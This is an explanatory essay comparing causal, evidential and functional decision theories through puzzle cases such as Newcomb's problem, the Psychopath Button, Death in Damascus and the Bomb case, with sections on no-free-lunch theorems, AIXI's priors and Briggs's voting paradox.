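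There is good reason to exclude problems that reward people for holding a theory, because anyone can write one for any theory, so they don't test how well a theory chooses. The words "or would do" are harder to justify. A commenter on the 2026 post argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair because it punishes people for taking the option with the best effects. Another pointed out that each camp can define fairness by its own kind of dependence, whether evidential, causal or logical. If the payoff in a fair problem had to depend only on the act itself, with everything else the same for all agents, Newcomb's problem would be unfair and CDT's best-known loss would no longer count against it. Skalse's problem would still be fair. Extending fairness to what agents would do therefore favours theories that take predictions into account.

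### Weighting the problems

If every theory loses in some problem, perhaps the best theory is the one that does best overall. The 2026 post measures this by weighting the payoff in each problem and adding up the results. Besides Newcomb's problem, it considers "Newcomb's Revenge", which pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and "Newcomb's Apology", which pays the same to anyone who would one-box. In both, the simulated agent wrongly believes that she faces the ordinary problem. The other two problems reward followers of one theory.

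| Problem | FDT earns | CDT earns |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Gift to followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Gift to followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The post treats Revenge and Apology as mirror images, and the two gifts as another such pair. If both problems in each pair get equal weight, they cancel out, and FDT leads by $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

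Without equal weights, the answer can change. Let *n*, *r* and *a* be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology, and leave the gifts equal. FDT's lead is then

999,000*n* + 1,000,000(*a* − *r*)

If *n* is 0.1 and *r* exceeds *a* by 0.1, CDT finishes $100 ahead. The two problems are symmetrical, but that doesn't show that they are equally common, and the post gives no other evidence that they are.

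One commenter defended FDT without relying on symmetry, pointing out that if someone designs a problem where one-boxing is plainly a bad decision, an agent following FDT will two-box. This is an advantage over always one-boxing, but only for an agent who knows which problem she is in. Another comment describes a small Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of Revenge, with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion, that depends on what the agent would do in the small problem. If both might occur and she cares about them equally, then under FDT she should take both boxes in the small problem. FDT therefore gives no answer to the small problem until someone specifies which other problems might occur and how much weight each gets. A sceptical commenter asked why an AI should assume that its own weights are accurate.

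Another commenter argued that the post's rules remove FDT's advantage altogether. If the predictor works by perfect simulation, a follower of CDT can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is, and she cares what the real agent wins. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of causing the box to be filled, an expected gain of $500,000, while two-boxing has a 50% chance of gaining her $1,000, an expected gain of $500. Because the first gain is larger, she would one-box too on this account.

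### No-free-lunch theorems

The post warns that without its rules, decision theory runs into the no-free-lunch theorems, which are results about search and learning. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known one for search in 1997. It concerns methods that look for high values of an unknown function by trying one input after another.

For example, a searcher may open two of three closed boxes, each of which either contains a prize or does not. There are eight possible arrangements, and she finds at least one prize in six of them whether she works from left to right, works from right to left, or opens the middle box first and uses its contents to choose the next. The theorem generalises this result to all methods that never repeat an input, which perform equally well when averaged over every possible function with equal weight.

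The theorem depends mainly on the equal weights, because they mean that the searcher can infer nothing about the unopened boxes from those she has opened. Suppose she learns that the right-hand box is always empty. Four arrangements then remain, and opening the left and middle boxes succeeds in three of them, while opening the right and middle boxes succeeds in only two. The theorem also measures effort only by the number of inputs tried, not by computing time.

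The theorem does not apply directly to Newcomb's problem or to Skalse's, where the agent knows how the payoffs work. It is more relevant to problems where the agent is deceived. A commenter imagined telling an agent that option A pays $10 and option B nothing, when the reverse is true. A "bad decision theory" that always does the opposite of CDT would get the $10. If such lies were as common as the truth, the stated payoffs would not help the agent choose, and the two theories would tie.

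Skalse shows that every theory loses in some problem, but one theory could still be far better on average. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, by contrast, all search methods tie on average, but only if we weight every function equally, and few people think the world is like that. The 2026 post sensibly concludes that anyone who runs into such a theorem needs a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the possibilities before any evidence comes in.

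### AIXI and the choice of prior

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a formal agent whose prior covers every environment a computer program could generate. AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, rules out those that conflict with its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as apparently the first complete theory of a "universal optimal rational agent" in an unknown environment.

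Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Other agents can still do better than AIXI in some environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the earth do better on earth, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car.

Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after any history, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. This includes foolish policies, such as always doing nothing. Any challenger that seems to beat that policy must at some point do something. Some environment runs normally up to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that does nothing there and zero forever to one that does anything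 else. The challenger does worse in that environment, so it does not beat the foolish policy everywhere. Rewards in these environments depend only on what the agent does, so the environments are fair in the sense that matters to decision theorists, although the agent does not know the rules in advance.

AIXI's prior is also less neutral than it looks. The length of a program depends on the idealised computer that runs it. The choice of computer hardly matters for pure prediction, since it changes the number of errors only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter show that this choice can completely change what AIXI does.

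Their construction starts with a policy that the prior is meant to make AIXI follow, again doing nothing. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. In one setting, this environment gets a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, leaving about 0.09 for an ordinary mixture of environments. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the expected reward from acting is at most about 0.09. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions until it acts. With a prior like this, AIXI can end up predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when guessing at random would get half.

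Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The trap fails in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, because a sufficiently far-sighted agent of this kind eventually learns to do as well as possible there. Extra exploration also helps, but it may require actions that the agent expects to be disastrous.

Giving simpler decision problems more weight doesn't avoid the difficulty. We would still have to choose a language for measuring simplicity, and that choice can determine which policy looks best.

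### Choosing by a vote of future selves

Skalse's argument and those about priors concern the payoffs a theory achieves. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, asks instead whether a theory's verdicts can meet every reasonable demand. Briggs treats a decision as an election in which the agent's possible future selves vote, each ranking the options knowing which one she took. A commenter in *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, explains that Briggs introduces two requirements for an adequate theory and proves that no theory can meet both.

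It takes only three options to see how reasonable requirements can clash in such an election. Suppose that we want a theory to respect unanimity: if every future self ranks one option above another, so does the theory. We also want it to ignore bystanders: when it compares two options, only the selves who take one of those two get a say. A highly reliable predictor has set these payoffs:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
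|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Take C | $300 | $100 | $200 |

An agent who takes A will be almost sure that the predictor expected A, so she ranks the options by the first column and prefers A to B. The self who takes B also prefers A to B. The self who takes C disagrees, but her opinion does not count here because she takes neither A nor B. If she had agreed, unanimity would have put A above B, and since her opinion makes no difference, A must be above B anyway. By the same reasoning, B is above C and C is above A, so the ranking is circular.

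Each theory violates one of the requirements. EDT violates unanimity in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends one-boxing even though both future selves think that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. CDT respects unanimity, but it lets selves who take neither of two options affect how those options are ranked. An agent who is nearly sure that she will take C expects about $300 from B and $100 from A, so CDT ranks B above A, even though the self who takes A and the self who takes B both prefer A.

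Briggs also considers benchmark theory, which the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed. It scores an option by subtracting the average payoff of all the options from that option's payoff, using the beliefs the agent would have after choosing it. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz describes an agent and her duplicate who will make the same choice between a red button, a green button and neither. Choosing neither pays $60 whatever the duplicate does. If both press green, green pays $0 and the average is $30, so green scores −30. If both choose neither, the average is $100, so neither scores −40. If both press red, red scores −35. Benchmark theory therefore recommends green, which is certain to pay less than choosing neither.

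One commenter on Briggs's paper complained that the result doesn't distinguish CDT from an "evil" version that always picks the worst option. That is true, but Briggs is offering only necessary conditions for a good theory. Another commenter suggested that voting paradoxes disappear once voters can report how strongly they prefer one option to another. That does not help with the table above, because the argument works however strong the preferences are. *Tournament Decision Theory*, which builds on Briggs's analogy, compares the options in pairs and picks a winner from the overall results. It accepts that adding an option can sometimes change how the others rank.

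Briggs does not think that the damage is widespread. In most decisions, the future selves agree, and so do all plausible theories.

### What is left of universal scope?

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, conclude from arguments like Skalse's that it is unrealistic to demand that a theory earn the most in every problem. They prefer to ask whether a theory makes an agent lose money when the agent could have walked away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her prediction is right 75% of the time. Buying a box therefore loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). But at most one box is empty, so the buyer must consider at least one of them at least 50% likely to contain $3. By CDT's calculation, buying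 that box gains at least 50 cents on average, so CDT recommends buying a box, while EDT recommends buying neither.

This test can count against a theory without requiring any theory to do best in every problem. A theory that applies to every problem need not do best in all of them either, because it may give the correct verdict in Skalse's problem even if it earns less there. The no-free-lunch theorems and the results about AIXI do not rule this out, since they compare how well methods perform.

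The voting argument threatens universal scope more directly. If rationality requires a theory both to respect unanimity and to ignore bystanders, no theory that ranks all the options can be right in every problem. A defender of universal scope has to reject one of these requirements or accept that some problems have no consistent ranking. Evidential decision theorists already reject unanimity in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theorists already let the agent's expectations about a third option affect her ranking of the other two. Both can still claim universal scope, but they have to explain why rationality doesn't impose the requirement they reject.

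Even if earnings don't matter, Skalse's problem raises another difficulty for CDT. An agent who can work out what CDT recommends has no stable belief about what is in the opaque box, and so no stable verdict about whether to take it. A causal decision theorist could call the problem incoherent for such an agent, but its rules are clear and anyone with two boxes and $3,000 could set it up. Otherwise, the theorist has to deny that the agent can always work out what CDT recommends, or accept that CDT sometimes permits no option.

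## What can a puzzle case show that an ordinary decision cannot?

Suppose two women have the same savings, and one buys a house while the other rents. They may follow different decision theories, but they may also disagree about where prices are heading, care differently about having a garden, or have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If the buyer ends up richer, she may just have been lucky. A puzzle case removes these explanations. Its author stipulates what the agent believes, what she wants and what she can do, and assumes that she calculates correctly. If two theories still give different verdicts, the difference comes from their rules.

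### Holding everything else fixed

The most important stipulation in a puzzle is often about causes. Schmidtz and Wright argue in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that someone who knows her choice can't affect what is in Newcomb's opaque box should take both boxes. But if she knows only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they think she should take one, because she can't rule out that her choice makes a difference. Whoever writes a puzzle can state which correlations are causal. In ordinary life nobody tells us, so two people who choose differently may simply disagree about the facts.

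An author can also rebuild a puzzle when something other than the rule might explain the verdict. The usual case against EDT is about a smoker whose habit and cancer risk have a common cause. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use a case about termites instead, because the smoking case requires the smoker to be unsure of her own desires and because Eells's defence of EDT applies to it.

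A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter arrives. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites, so under EDT paying is worth −$1,000, refusing is worth −$1,000,000, and she pays. Under CDT she refuses, because paying does not get rid of termites. Under FDT she also refuses, because her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

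### The Psychopath Button

Egan (2005) uses a similar puzzle against CDT in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Pressing it doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath.

Let pressing be worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let not pressing be worth 0. He currently gives himself a 0.05 probability of being a psychopath, but a 0.95 probability if he presses. The value of pressing is then:

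- Under CDT: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5
- Under EDT: 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

By this calculation, CDT recommends pressing the button and EDT recommends leaving it alone. Paul's beliefs and desires are the same in both lines, so the gap of 99 comes entirely from whether the rule uses 0.05 or 0.95.

Paul's beliefs are consistent only if he thinks he is unlikely to press the button. If he gave pressing a 10% chance, this alone would make his probability of being a psychopath at least 0.095. To keep that probability at 0.05, he must start out giving pressing a chance of at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

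Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Paul to press. He argues that when an agent has two options, it is generally irrational to choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, unless a small chance of something very good makes up for it. CDT permits such choices because it uses the agent's present beliefs about how outcomes depend on her acts and ignores what the act itself would reveal. Ignoring that evidence is also how CDT avoids EDT's verdict about the smoker, so a causal decision theorist cannot simply start counting it. Egan rejects EDT too, and offers no third theory.

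In another of his examples, an oracle that an agent believes to be infallible predicts that a rabid dog will bite her. The sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. But suppose she is confident in a plan to poison the neighbours' dogs, and relies on that confidence without considering what the prediction implies about the plan. CDT may then favour poisoning the dogs.

CDT's formula doesn't specify whether to use the probabilities an agent has before or after she makes up her mind. Ordinary decisions rarely reveal this. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has the same probability of rain before and after she decides, so she could follow CDT for years without noticing the omission.

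### Death in Damascus

Paul's two options are very different, but an agent can have the same trouble with options that are nearly alike. The standard example comes from philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who took it from literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death, whose predictions are perfect, has already predicted which city the man will be in and will go there whatever happens. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000.

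Let *p* be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, his options are worth:

- Staying: 1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- Fleeing: 1,000 × *p* − 1

If *p* is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But if the man decides to flee, he must conclude that Death will be in Aleppo. His *p* drops to 0, so staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing is worth −$1. If he then decides to stay, *p* rises to 1 and fleeing looks better again.

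EDT and FDT both recommend staying. An evidential decision theorist reasons that the man will die either way and may as well save the dollar. A defender of FDT reasons that Death has modelled the man's decision procedure, so if that procedure had given a different answer, Death would have gone to the other city.

Paul has the same problem. Once he decides to press, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.95, and pressing is worth −94.5. Once he decides not to press, that probability falls below 0.05, and pressing is worth more than 4.5. Whatever he decides, CDT then favours the other option.

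The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have after making the decision. Jeffrey introduced the test to make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, where only two-boxing is ratifiable. The test helps less in these puzzles because neither the man in Damascus nor Paul has a ratifiable option, so if only ratifiable decisions were rational, neither man could decide rationally.

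Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, keeps the idea behind the test, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, but applies it to the process of deliberation. He builds on work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. When Paul finds that pressing is worth 4.5, he becomes only a little more confident that he will press. That makes him a little more confident that he is a psychopath, and then he calculates again.

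Suppose, for simplicity, that Paul is sure every psychopath would press the button. If *x* is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.95*x*, and pressing is worth 10 − 104.5*x*.

| Probability that Paul will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.053 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.6 |
| 0.096 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.150 | 0.143 | −5.7 |

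Pressing looks good when the probability is below 0.096 and bad when it is above, so the probability moves towards that value from either side. Paul's deliberation therefore settles at about 0.096, where pressing and not pressing are equally good. For the man in Damascus, the two options are equally good at *p* = 0.5005. Arntzenius argues that there is always at least one point where deliberation can settle if the agent has finitely many options and possible situations and her beliefs change smoothly as she deliberates.

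It is less clear what Paul should do when he gets there. Arntzenius's revised theory evaluates Paul's beliefs about what he will do and does not specify which act is rational, which Arntzenius admits is odd. The philosopher James Joyce's similar theory permits any of the options at this point. Schwarz agrees that under CDT Paul should end up undecided, and thinks it superficial to say that CDT recommends pressing.

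Soares and Levinstein assume that such an agent acts as if tossing a coin weighted to match her final probabilities. Paul would then press the button about one time in ten. They consider this close to the right answer, since he probably doesn't press. But if 95% of the people who press are psychopaths, agents who press at this rate average about −9 (0.096 × −94.5), while those who never press get 0.

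### New puzzles for the revised theory

Once causal decision theorists had revised their theory, their critics could design puzzles to test the revision. Soares and Levinstein take one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and for $1 the man can buy a coin to choose his city at random. Death can foresee whether he buys the coin but not how it lands. Buying it gives him a 50% chance of surviving; otherwise he is certain to die.

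Under CDT, the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is, because it costs $1 and gives the man an even chance of a $1,000 life. Staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and going to Aleppo is worth 1,000 × *p*, so one of them is always worth at least $500, and CDT rejects the coin. *Dicing with death*, a post defending CDT, objects that this reasoning ignores deliberation, since the man cannot rationally resolve to go to either city. But when he is evenly balanced between them, each city is worth $500 to him and the coin is still worth $499.

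Soares and Levinstein accept that another version of CDT might recommend the coin, and they offer a case that doesn't depend on the details of deliberation. In this case, the man can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb is expensive, but if he dies there he gets to talk to the gods, which he values highly.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
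| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than both other options in every column, so no amount of deliberation will make it the best choice under any standard version of CDT. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets $500 if he climbs and nothing if he goes to either city. EDT and FDT therefore recommend climbing.

An observer could watch someone hesitate over a difficult choice without knowing whether she was weighing her options causally, updating her beliefs as she went, or just nervous. It would be hard to find an ordinary decision that separated these possibilities. In the Olympus case, the payoffs are set so that changing her beliefs would fix nothing.

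### From implication to error

The Olympus table shows that CDT will not recommend climbing, but it takes a further premise to conclude that refusing to climb is irrational, for example that a rational agent avoids options that will predictably leave her with less. Causal decision theorists already reject that premise in Newcomb's problem. They can reject it on Olympus for the same reason, because wherever Death is, the man would have done better by going to a city.

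Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, then Egan's don't either. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about the button and can see why a causal decision theorist might press it, since pressing it is only evidence of a condition that Paul cannot change. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also denies that the button is a counterexample.

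If a woman decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes and then recalculates, CDT still recommends taking both, but if Paul decides to press and then recalculates, CDT recommends against pressing. This follows from the stipulated numbers and doesn't depend on intuitions about psychopaths. So the puzzle establishes that CDT is incomplete until someone specifies which of Paul's successive beliefs he should use. Whether pressing would be irrational is a separate question, and so far the main evidence about it is what people think when they read the story.

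### How far can we trust people's verdicts?

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, the most famous puzzle in decision theory. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The other 714 skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it.

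Specialists agree with each other more than other philosophers do. In *2020 PhilPapers survey results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, or roughly 35 people against 10. The specialists may have noticed something that other philosophers miss. But people who like causal reasoning may also be more likely to take up decision theory, or specialists may learn two-boxing from their teachers, and the percentages can't distinguish these explanations.

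Soares and Levinstein accept that opinions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to be convincing evidence for either side. They prefer to argue from Damascus and Olympus, where they think the right answers are relatively clear. Egan thinks nearly everyone finds it irrational to press the button, though he says some people disagree with him about another of his cases. These are impressions, and neither source reports a survey of opinions about the newer puzzles.

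Even when people agree, they may not be judging the problem as its author wrote it. The author can stipulate that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, but a reader may still say he shouldn't press the button because doing so would be mass murder. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may not believe that her choice has no effect on the contents. If so, by Schmidtz and Wright's reasoning, she may be choosing sensibly for the situation she has in mind, and her answer is little evidence for or against EDT.

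Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests another explanation for some of these verdicts. Many people dislike risk and will turn down a gamble with a positive expected value if it could go very badly, and Paul's gamble could kill him. A second puzzle could test whether people are reacting to this risk. Suppose a button kills whoever presses it with probability 0.05 and otherwise gives them something worth 10, and pressing it is no evidence of anything. EDT and CDT both value pressing this button at 4.5. Anyone who refuses to press it as well may be reacting to the danger rather than to anything the two theories disagree about.

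Sometimes a puzzle leaves out a detail that a theory needs. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, asks how Death decides whom to warn. He can't warn everyone who would otherwise die, because someone who would have died in Damascus might hear the warning, flee to Aleppo and survive. Death's rule for choosing makes no difference under EDT, since the man he warns expects to die in either city. But some theories related to FDT have the agent choose a policy for what to do if Death speaks, and that policy may affect whether Death speaks. An agent who follows one of these theories can't work out what to do until someone specifies Death's rule.

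### Fitting a theory to its cases

Egan's puzzles led some philosophers to replace CDT. Wedgwood designed his benchmark theory, outlined in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, to stay as close as possible to CDT while giving the verdicts Egan wants. A theory built to match a set of verdicts may overfit them, so a case that played no part in its design is a better test. Benchmark theory did badly on one such case, Schwarz's choice between coloured buttons.

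FDT is easier to fit to cases because its verdict depends on how someone draws the diagram of what depends on the agent's decision procedure. Soares and Levinstein apply it to the button by assuming that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how a person would act in various circumstances. On that assumption, if Paul's decision procedure had led him to press the button, he would have been a psychopath, so he should not press it.

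They draw a different diagram for Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. In the version they discuss, a woman is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so that they always miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, as against one in ten without it. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7. Calculated from the proportion of the whole population with the lesion, it is worth

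0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

Soares and Levinstein reason that a lesion cannot change what FDT recommends, because FDT is a fixed mathematical function. The lesion must affect behaviour in some other way. They suppose that some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and that FDT determines the choice only in the remaining cases. In those cases, shooting is not evidence of a lesion, so FDT uses the figure of one in five and recommends shooting.

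They note that they could have modelled the button this way too. If psychopathy sometimes overrides Paul's decisions but has no connection with what FDT recommends, then his probability of being a psychopath stays at 0.05 when FDT is in control, and FDT recommends pressing. They have reasons for both diagrams and acknowledge that filling in the details differently makes a different problem. But since nobody has a general method for drawing these diagrams, a theorist could choose one after seeing which verdict it leads to. A sensible verdict about the button would then be better evidence that the theorist has good judgement than that the theory is sound.

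FDT looks less plausible in cases other than those its defenders favour. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. He will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT he should refuse, because a man who would refuse is less likely to be threatened. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the man has already been threatened. But he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

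In Schwarz's other example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A man who followed CDT would stay childless and have a much better life.

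Schwarz also objects that the standard theories have support besides verdicts on cases. Decision theorists have proved that someone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Critics can examine those axioms without consulting anyone's intuitions about predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt one of these theorems, by Joyce, to FDT. Schwarz doubts it, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain consistent when she supposes that she acts differently, and FDT requires her to suppose something mathematically impossible.

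### The Bomb case

The philosopher William MacAskill devised perhaps the best-known case against FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box because the simulation chose the right one. If the simulation had chosen the left box, there would be no bomb. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else.

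EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100, because she can see the bomb in the left box. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if her procedure had chosen left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, and the box would have been safe.

Defenders of FDT reply that we should compare the two policies before the predictor acts. An agent who would take the right box loses $100, while one who would take the left box loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case she dies. If her life is worth *V* dollars to her and the predictor's error rate is *e*, the left-box policy has an expected loss of *e* × *V*. With *e* at one in a trillion trillion, that policy is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. On this view, the story describes an extremely rare bad outcome of a good policy. Critics answer that the agent is already standing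 in front of a bomb and can pay $100 to save her life, so she is not choosing a policy in advance.

Both sides agree on what FDT recommends here but disagree about whether that makes it wrong. The case also depends on an error rate too small for anyone to picture. Most people who saw the bomb would probably conclude that the predictor was less reliable than they had heard, which could change what FDT recommends. If the agent values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends the left box only when the predictor makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000. With a less accurate predictor, FDT also recommends paying the $100.

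## What counts as doing well in a test?

If people's verdicts on puzzle cases are unreliable, we could instead judge decision theories by their results, for example by giving followers of EDT and CDT the same problems and recording what they win. But results favour a theory only if people agree on how to score them. In Newcomb's problem, money seems an obvious score because the agent wants nothing else. Both sides already agree that one-boxers would end up with more money, but they disagree about whether this shows that one-boxers choose better.

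### The argument from riches

Decision theorists call this dispute "Why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt that one-boxers used against two-boxers. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a version of the argument by Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing foreseeably pays more on average than the two-boxing that CDT recommends, and conclude that it is rational to take one box.

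The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "there were no millions to be had" by the time they chose. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

To show that one-boxers had to accept this moral too, Lewis needed a predictor who could make followers of EDT poor in the same way. Suppose the predictor promises a million to anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT forbids. If EDT forbids two-boxing, then two-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if EDT forbids one-boxing. Because the story contradicts itself, Lewis could not use it, and he called the dispute a standoff.

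Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports the two-boxers with a comparison. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box of anyone who seems to have blue eyes and leaves everyone else's box empty. Every month, a blue-eyed woman takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed woman takes both and usually gets $1,000. The blue-eyed woman is richer, but she leaves $1,000 behind each time, while the green-eyed woman could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, except that the predictor rewards some feature of people's brains.

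Evidential decision theorists can reject Wells's comparison. A woman who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing from her choice about what is in the box, so even under evidential decision theory (EDT) she should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about what is in the box. The comparison works only if this difference is irrelevant, but under EDT it matters.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions whether two-boxers lack the opportunity to get the million. He adapts an example from the debate about free will. A man can press button O, which pays him $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that always occurs a few seconds before someone decides to press M, and sometimes occurs before they press O. If the chip detects the pattern, someone called Black reprograms the machine so that either button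 pays an extra $1,000,000. The man knows all this. The chip detects nothing, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

Ahmed argues that the man could have pressed M, and that Black had left him no way to press M without getting the million. If so, the man had an opportunity to get the million. Ahmed assumes that Black can remove an opportunity just by standing ready to intervene, as philosophers who use such examples typically hold. A two-boxer might answer that the man could not have pressed M without the pattern, but then it is doubtful that he had a choice between the buttons.

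### Total winnings or what a choice adds

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe does not want to say that rational choice has nothing to do with getting rich. After several failed attempts, she proposes to score people by how much their choices add to their wealth. An heir may be rich and still a bad investor, so to judge his investments we ask how rich he would have been if he had chosen differently. The amount a choice adds is its payoff minus the payoff of the other option, with the contents of the boxes held fixed.

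With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the two scores rank the choices in opposite orders:

| Score | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Average amount the choice adds | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

Both rows describe the same rounds of the same game. Playing more rounds would make the averages more reliable, but it would not show which row to use.

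Chloe's score has the awkward consequence that the choice with the better score can earn less money. Suppose one envelope always contains $20. Another contains $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected the player to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. A player who takes the $20 gives up an average of $90 from the other envelope, which Chloe scores as a $70 loss. A player who takes the other envelope gets $10 on average and gives up $20, a loss of only $10. Chloe therefore recommends the second envelope, even though people who take it end up with half as much money on average. Erica calls this silly, and the two never agree.

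### Greene's experiments

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug. Decision theorists often start with axioms about rational preference and derive a rule from them. Greene would first find out which rules succeed and look for their foundations afterwards. He takes this approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. According to Greene, players who follow standard game theory answer at random and win half the time. Most people say heads and win much more often. Schelling thought the best rule anyone could find for such a game was rational, however people justified it.

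It is harder to say what a rule's results are when the agent may have false beliefs. In Nozick's original story, the agent has great confidence in the predictor, but this does not guarantee that the predictor is any good. If it is only guessing, one-boxers will not do better than two-boxers. Greene deals with this by turning the description of a problem into an idealised experiment:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs, and anything else that matters to the decision, in as much detail as necessary.
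2. Imagine a situation in which her beliefs match the real chances, so that anything she considers 90% likely has a 90% chance of happening.
3. Work out the average results in that situation for different acts or different theories.

Greene calls the imagined situation an experimental resolution of the problem. If the agent thinks that the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, then the predictor has that accuracy in the experiment. Greene points out that philosophers already rely on something like this when they say that one-boxers tend to be richer. The experiment also removes limits on the agent's ability to calculate when testing idealised theories, but keeps those limits when testing realistic ones.

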